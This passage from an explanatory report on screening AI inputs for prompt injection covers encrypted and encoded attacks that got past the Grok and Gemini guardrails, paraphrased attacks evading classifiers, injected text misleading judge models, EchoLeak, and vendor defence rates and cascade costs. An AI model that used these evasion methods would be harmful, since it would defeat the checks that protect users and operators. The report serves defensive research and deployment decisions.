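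A table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would garble a genuine Russian email, so a company with international customers might apply it only to words that mix alphabets. The protected model should also receive the cleaned text, because if the software deletes invisible characters only from the screen's copy, it could delete an instruction that the model still receives.

### Instructions that the screen can't decode

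Encoded text is harder to clean up because the screen may be unable to recover the original. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a researcher at the security company Adversa got encrypted instructions past the safeguards of the assistants Grok and Gemini. The attack worked because the assistants could read the instructions but a scan of static text could not. The article gives no success rate, but it says Grok was still leaking data at the time of publication, although Adversa had issued its warning in June.

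Language-model screens fail on encoded text too. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two language models trained to detect harmful content. For each of three common encodings, each model blocked 0 of 100 harmful prompts (95% confidence interval 0% to 4%). *TRACE* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about 18 guardrail models. These tests covered harmful content, not injection, but an injection screen would face the same difficulty.

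A guard may fail to block encoded text because it can't decode it, or it may fail even though its underlying model can decode it. *Unread or Unenforced?* tests which is the case by having the underlying model write out the decoded text. A developer could run the same test before choosing a fix, since a decoder would help in the first case and further training might be enough in the second.

*DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that deciphers a prompt before judging it. The guardrail blocked 74 to 98 percentage points more of the disguised jailbreaks than OpenAI's moderation filter. A gain that large mostly reflects how little the moderation filter caught. The result suggests that detecting an attack is often fairly easy once the text is readable.

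However, a decoder has to recognise the encoding. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) examined a scanner for agents that make payments. The scanner caught look-alike letters and invisible characters unaided but needed a separate decoder for two other encodings. The researchers didn't test text encoded more than once, which would require repeated decoding. The scanner also flagged 6 of 50 harmless texts chosen to be difficult (12%), including policy documents, code and tutorials. Extra decoders could raise that rate by producing more text to scan.

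A test needs harmless encoded text as well as attacks, so that it also measures how often a screen blocks harmless input. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes this point about language models. It applies to screens too, because a screen that blocked every encoded passage would also block harmless attachments and identifiers.

Decoding text in advance does little against encryption if the screen can't decrypt the text. Townsend (2026), in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, reports that the instructions stayed hidden until they were decrypted inside a trusted execution environment. If an assistant decrypts text by running a tool, a developer can screen the tool's output before the model reads it. This would not work if the model decoded the text in its own reasoning, or if the vendor ran the tool where the developer couldn't intercept the output.

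### Flagging text because it is unreadable

A screen can also flag encoded text without decoding it. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, do this by counting tokens. A tokeniser has single tokens for common words and word fragments, but it has to split unfamiliar strings into shorter pieces. They calculate

average characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

and flag a text if the average is below a threshold. In their example, a 613-character passage from a speech takes 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokeniser, an average of 4.8 characters. The same passage in a simple cipher takes 294 tokens, an average of 2.1. The threshold for that tokeniser is 2.92, so the filter passes the original and flags the cipher.

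Researchers tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts, each in its original form and in five encodings. Its accuracy was at least 99.1% for every encoding with all four tokenisers. The published figures imply that it flagged no more than about 1% of the original prompts. The filter adds almost no computation, since software has to tokenise the text anyway.

The false-alarm rate would probably be higher on an agent's tool outputs, because web addresses, order numbers and code also split into short tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan tested only prompts, and their method was much less accurate on ordinary prose in Chinese and Arabic. They propose adding a second tokeniser, trained mainly on English, to recognise such scripts, but they don't try to detect encoded text written in them.

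An attacker can also place a short encoded passage inside a long normal document, which keeps the document's average number of characters per token high. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest checking a sliding window of tokens, such as five at a time. This would find short passages but give the filter many more chances to flag a harmless product code. A developer could reduce the harm from false positives by sending flagged passages to a decoder or a judge instead of blocking them.

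This filter might have flagged the encrypted instructions in the Grok report without decrypting them, though nobody appears to have tried it. It can't detect an attack written in plain words.

### Attacks worded as ordinary requests

A character filter can't repair a paraphrased attack, because its letters and words are already normal. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) reports that rewording attacks cut a classifier's accuracy from 95.91% to 65.26%. The attacks usually became most evasive in the second round of rewording. Also changing their grammar and formatting seemed to make the reworded attacks less effective, perhaps because it gave the classifier something unusual to detect.

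The winning emails in the public contest often read like notes from a colleague, and some got past both the classifier and the judge. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that classifiers handle paraphrase better than lists of forbidden phrases do, but also flag many legitimate questions about attacks.

HASTE retrains the classifier on the prompts that evaded it, but this may help only against similar attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examined models that score text, such as those that rank search results. Training them against automated changes to individual words did not reliably protect them from injected content, and sometimes made them more vulnerable to it. Training on injected content most clearly improved resistance to injection, but helped less against the other attacks. A developer therefore has to retrain on several types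 of attack and test on types left out of training.

Retraining a classifier on attacks that resemble ordinary requests may also make it flag ordinary requests. The usual remedy is to add harmless examples that look like attacks, as Li and Liu did for PIGuard. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that this nearly eliminated false alarms on harmless prompts like those added in training, but left most of the false alarms on security-related prompts from public sources. Adding more examples of the same kind didn't help.

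One of their detectors had an F1 above 0.98 in the ordinary test but flagged about a third of those public prompts. For the three detectors they trained themselves, no threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. Shire and Kim chose difficult prompts on purpose, so these rates don't estimate false alarms in everyday use. But a company whose staff often write about security would do well to train its detector on its own messages. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on harmless prompts from the right source would close the gap.

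### Instructions aimed at the judge

*Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, October 2025), written for the security company HiddenLayer, showed that text under review could mislead the judge models in OpenAI's Guardrails library. It did not measure a success rate. McCauley and Schulz conclude, as Lakera does, that a judge shares the weakness of the model it protects. It is unclear how serious that weakness is, since the fixed passage in Biswas's test had only a modest effect on the judge.

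Jev, the decision model that picks answers and writes no text, has a similar weakness. In *Jev as a judge*, written for the monitoring company Datadog, Frichette and Al-Kassar (2026) showed on 15 October that fake policy text could steer Jev's decisions and get past a LangChain safeguard that uses Jev to rate the risk of tool calls. The same day, Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« Sous le capot, ce sont des LLM »* that HiddenLayer had diverted a web-browsing agent that relied on Jev.

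These reports show that restricting a model to a fixed set of answers doesn't prevent injection, a question Jev's design left open. A narrow classifier such as Prompt Guard avoids this weakness, but attackers can still evade it.

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested defences on Laya, an open decision model whose parameters they could change. Laya sorted texts such as customer messages into categories and did not screen for injections, so the exact figures may not carry over to injection screens. The first defence, software that rewrites suspicious text before the model reads it, cut the success of the attacks it was designed for by 72%, but that of unfamiliar attack sentences by only 27%.

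Retraining on altered copies of the training texts worked much better against sentences than against altered characters. Unfamiliar sentences succeeded 3% of the time against the retrained model, compared with 33% against a control model retrained on the same number of unaltered copies. Retraining did little against altered characters, which turned 20% of the retrained model's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 25% of the control's. Normalising the text could complement retraining, because the two defences address different weaknesses.

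Even the retrained model was less secure than its average suggests. Across 34 unfamiliar attack texts, the average success rate was 5%. An attacker who could use whichever of the 34 worked best on each item succeeded 58% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been

1 − 0.95^34 = 83%.

The real figure is lower because most of the attacks failed on some items. The estimate also assumes that the attacker can see the model's probabilities and try every text. A service could make this harder by hiding its scores and limiting repeated attempts.

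A third defence looks for signs of manipulation in the verdict. Software removes the names of the possible answers and measures how much the model's probabilities change. A large change suggests the text was biasing the model towards a particular answer. This check had an AUROC of 0.95 for unfamiliar sentences but 0.46 for altered characters, slightly worse than guessing. Khan and P set its thresholds to give 5% false alarms on familiar data, but the rate was between 8% and 18% on an unfamiliar set of categories and on other languages.

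### How common these failures are

A case report can prove that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. HiddenLayer's demonstration might have succeeded on the first attempt or the hundredth, and researchers have little reason to publish failed attempts. Khan and P cite two benchmarks of hosted decision models. In one, an injected sentence changed the model's choice in 1.8% of cases, and in the other, an added opinion changed 12.1% of decisions. Those rates are far lower than a reader of the Jev reports might expect, although an attacker free to revise the text would succeed more often.

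The reports are also weak evidence of harm. The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* classes the 2024 Prompt Guard finding as a hazard because nobody had reported damage. In the model card for the first version, Meta argued that the classifier was usually worth deploying despite its limitations, since less motivated attackers use common techniques that are easy to detect. That is plausible, but published bypasses can also become common.

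Many of the people reporting these failures work for companies that sell security products, including Robust Intelligence, HiddenLayer and Adversa. Frichette and Al-Kassar work for Datadog, whose AI Guard product uses a judge model, so they were testing a possible alternative to their employer's approach. These commercial interests affect which products get tested and which remedies the reports recommend, but they don't make the demonstrations wrong, and other researchers can repeat those that use public software. HiddenLayer, for instance, recommends independent layers of protection, which may be good advice, but it didn't measure how well such layers work in its demonstration.

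## Screens in deployed products: speed, cost and layering

Meta, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI screen untrusted content in their own products and combine the screens with other defences. Most of the public information comes from the companies themselves, so it is good evidence of what they run but weaker evidence of how well it works.

### Where the screens sit

Chennabasappa and colleagues report that Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production. The system includes Prompt Guard 2, a narrow classifier that reads incoming text.

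Microsoft runs injection classifiers at several points in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. In July 2026 it also announced a screen that acts before a message reaches the mailbox. According to Microsoft's customer notice *MC1422060*, Defender for Office 365 quarantines emails it identifies as prompt injections, and the feature is on by default for eligible customers. Quarantine prevents an assistant from following instructions in the email, but a false alarm also hides the message from its human reader.

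Google's classifiers filter emails and files when a user asks Gemini about them. Gavish describes a second group of defences built on language models, which Google improves by rewriting their instructions. Some of these may be judges, but Gavish doesn't say whether they run separately from the assistant's own model.

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a classifier that checks every page the agent in Google's browser sees. The classifier runs at the same time as the model that plans the agent's next step, so the planning model may read an attack before the classifier finishes. Chrome still blocks actions based on content that the classifier flags. Running the two in parallel adds no delay as long as the classifier finishes before the planning model.

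Anthropic scans all the untrusted content that Claude reads in the browser, including manipulated images and deceptive buttons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a screen that checks files, web pages and command output for its programming agent. If the content looks like an attack, the screen passes it on with a warning. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but a real attack still reaches the model, which has to resist it. Anthropic calls the screen a probe but doesn't specify whether it reads Claude's internal states.

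OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes several AI monitors that identify and block attacks, and that the company can update quickly when it discovers a new attack. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that Operator, its browsing agent, has a monitor that reads the current screenshot and pauses the agent if anything looks suspicious. These descriptions would fit either a narrow classifier or a judge.

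A developer who builds on another company's platform may have less choice about where to put a screen. *Securing AI agents* (Matsuzaki, 2026) compares two designs for Datadog. In an agent that Amazon manages, the developer's code runs only when the agent calls a tool, and it receives the details of that call but not the conversation. Even a capable screen there can't compare a tool's output with the user's request. A developer who runs the agent's loop can give the screen both the output and the request.

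### What the companies expect screens to miss

OpenAI, the most pessimistic of the five, reports that screens between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks, the kind that read like ordinary correspondence. Its Safe Url system asks users before information from a conversation goes to a third party. It can also block the transfer and tell the agent to find another way.

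Parker likewise accepts that Chrome's classifier can't flag everything. Chrome adds a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so instructions on the page can't reach it directly. Claude Code has a similar check, which reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' outputs.

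Keeping suspect text away from the judge protects it from injection better than any of the markers or output limits that developers use on input screens. An input screen can't use this defence because it has to read the suspect text. Even when a judge reviews only an agent's proposed action, the separation may be incomplete, since an attacker might influence part of that action, such as an address the agent copied from the page.

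Microsoft designs its products on the assumption that some injections will succeed. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as Prompt Shields, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. For example, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through the web address of an image, Microsoft added a deterministic block on that route. The block applies regardless of what the model writes, so it works even when every screen has missed the injection, but it covers only the routes that Microsoft has thought of.

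EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a 2025 vulnerability, showed that instructions in an attacker's email could get past the production classifiers protecting Microsoft 365 Copilot. Google says EchoLeak's method of leaking data through images doesn't work on Gemini because Gemini doesn't display images from external addresses.

Microsoft's customers have since gained a stricter option. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a rule that stops Copilot from using email from outside the organisation, and mentions EchoLeak as an example of the danger. The rule depends only on where a message came from, so rewording the message cannot evade it. However, it also prevents Copilot from helping with email from the organisation's own customers.

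*Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) compares the rule with the quarantine and notes that the rule also applies to messages that arrived before an administrator turned it on. Both features appeared about a year after the EchoLeak vulnerability, so it was probably not the only reason for them.

### The rates that companies publish

Anthropic's figures for its browser extension are among the most detailed. They show how often an automated attacker succeeded against each model alone, with the safeguards from the extension's first release, and with improved safeguards.

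| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards prevented about one in 20 of the attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, while the improved ones prevented more than four in five. So an injection classifier is little assurance of protection unless the vendor also reports how well it works. Anthropic improved both the classifiers and what happens after they flag something, and the figures don't separate the effects of the two changes.

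Persistent attackers do better than these averages suggest. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card, a safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a different setting from the browser tests, where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

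In its model card, Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, the smaller version 78.4%, and ProtectAI's classifier 22.2%, all at thresholds that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. Meta also warns that attackers may develop methods specifically to get past its classifier.

VentureBeat reports 96% recall for a classifier in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, but that classifier detects biology-related content, not prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked directly through chat and worked more often through tools. This is a reason to screen tool outputs, though the figures describe the model's behaviour and not a screen's.

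The most impressive recent result is for Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent act without asking the user to approve each step. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent models. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and repeating a scenario in which the attack failed adds little information. If the 72 were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would still be compatible with about 4% of attacks working.

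Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. The main version of the attack worked in three of five runs. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that the attack was not among the 72 scenarios, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Attack success rates near zero also make it harder to tell what a screen contributes. The Decoder reports that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the model would have resisted those attacks without a screen, the test cannot show whether a screen works.

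These figures aren't comparable, because each company chose its own attacks, product and measure. Outsiders mostly don't know what share of ordinary traffic the screens flag, where the thresholds are set, or how many real attacks got through.

### The delay and price of each check

According to Meta's model card, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 takes 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre processor, and the smaller version takes 19.3 milliseconds. But the smaller version's recall was about nine percentage points lower on Meta's private jailbreak test, at the same false-positive rate.

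Matsuzaki timed Datadog's judge, AI Guard, in a demonstration where an agent read and summarised a bug report. Six checks took between 1.46 and 2.16 seconds each, and more than 10 seconds in total. The two checks on tool outputs averaged about 1.5 seconds, close to the time Le and colleagues measured for the judge that GovTech uses.

Suppose an agent reads 20 tool outputs one after another, each short enough for the classifier to process at once. The added delay is

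total delay = 20 × time per check,

which is 0.4 seconds with the smaller Prompt Guard 2, 1.8 seconds with the larger one, and 30 seconds with a judge that takes 1.5 seconds. A user might not notice the first two, but would certainly notice the third. The gap would be somewhat smaller if the developer ran the classifier on a distant server, because Meta's figures cover only the computation.

The price of a check depends on the judge's model and the length of its instructions, and the companies' accounts don't include a figure. Assumed prices can show the likely scale. If a judge reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and a 500-token output at $1 per million tokens, a million checks cost $1,500, plus the cost of the tokens the judge writes. An A100 running the larger Prompt Guard 2 continuously would get through about 39,000 checks an hour, so at $2 an hour a million checks would cost about $51.

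The classifier is therefore about 30 times cheaper in this example. The smaller version would cost up to 75% less than the larger one, according to Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025). But a developer with little traffic would pay for a processor that is idle most of the time, and might spend less on a judge.

### Sending only doubtful cases to the judge

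A cascade uses a fast classifier for most texts and a judge for the rest. The developer sets two thresholds, say 0.1 and 0.9, and the software follows these steps:

1. The classifier scores the text.
2. If the score is below 0.1, the text goes straight to the protected model.
3. If the score is above 0.9, the software blocks the text.
4. If the score is in between, the judge reads the text and decides.

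If c is the classifier's time, j the judge's time and q the share of texts that go to the judge, the average delay for 20 outputs is

20 × (c + q × j).

If the cascade uses the larger Prompt Guard 2 and a 1.5-second judge, and a tenth of outputs fall in the middle band, this is 20 × (0.092 + 0.1 × 1.5), or about 4.8 seconds. The cascade is faster than the judge alone as long as less than about 94% of outputs go to the judge. A million checks would cost about $201 at the assumed prices.

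The saving comes at the expense of recall. Suppose the classifier scores 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts as follows.

| Classifier's score | Attacks | Harmless texts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 40 | 2 | blocked |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 30 | 100 | sent to the judge |
| Below 0.1 | 30 | 898 | passed |

If the judge flags 90% of the attacks it reads and 5% of the harmless texts, it catches 27 of the 30 attacks in the middle band, bringing the cascade's recall to 67%. The classifier lets another 30 attacks through without sending them to the judge, so even a perfect judge could raise recall only to 70%.

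The developer could lower the bottom threshold to send more texts to the judge, but this helps only if the missed attacks score near that threshold. In Biswas's tests, the attacks that classifiers missed scored close to zero on average, and sending similar attacks to the judge could mean sending it a large share of harmless texts too.

The alternative is to run both screens on every text and block any text that either one flags. Here the classifier flags texts it scores above 0.9, and the judge's error rates don't depend on the classifier's score.

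| Arrangement | Recall | False-positive rate | Delay for 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 40% | 0.2% | 1.8 seconds |
| Cascade | 67% | 0.7% | 4.8 seconds |
| Judge alone | 90% | 5.0% | 30 seconds |
| Both, block on either flag | 94% | 5.2% | 30 seconds |

Running both screens on every input catches far more attacks than the cascade, but the user always waits for the judge, and the false-positive rate is more than seven times as high. The 94% catch rate is optimistic because it assumes the two screens' errors are independent, and their misses overlapped in the public email contest.

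A developer who chooses a cascade can estimate what it misses by running the judge on a random sample of the passed texts later, when delay no longer matters. This could show whether the classifier is confidently passing attacks that the judge would have caught, but it would not find attacks that both miss.

### A cascade with published error rates

Anthropic gives error rates for a two-stage cascade in Claude Code. The cascade reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to judge the agent's actions, so it is not an input screen. Both stages use Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second reasons in writing about the same material and makes the final decision.

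| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, and fewer than a tenth of ordinary actions needed it. It also let through about 39 of the 1,000 data leaks that the first stage had caught. The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%.

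This cascade avoids most of the confident misses in the invented example because its first stage is a capable language model set to block more than it should. A small classifier could replace that model only if it missed equally few attacks. Using one model for both stages also saves money, because the two prompts differ only in the final instruction and the second stage can reuse almost all of the first stage's processing.

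A false alarm in auto mode rarely ends the task. The agent receives the refusal and can try a safer approach, and the software asks the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Asking the user every time would probably be less safe. Willison describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

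A check that compares actions with the user's request depends on the user's messages being trustworthy. InfoQ describes an exercise in which a phishing attack led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible-looking instruction. A screen on tool outputs would not have inspected that instruction, and the check would have treated it as permission.
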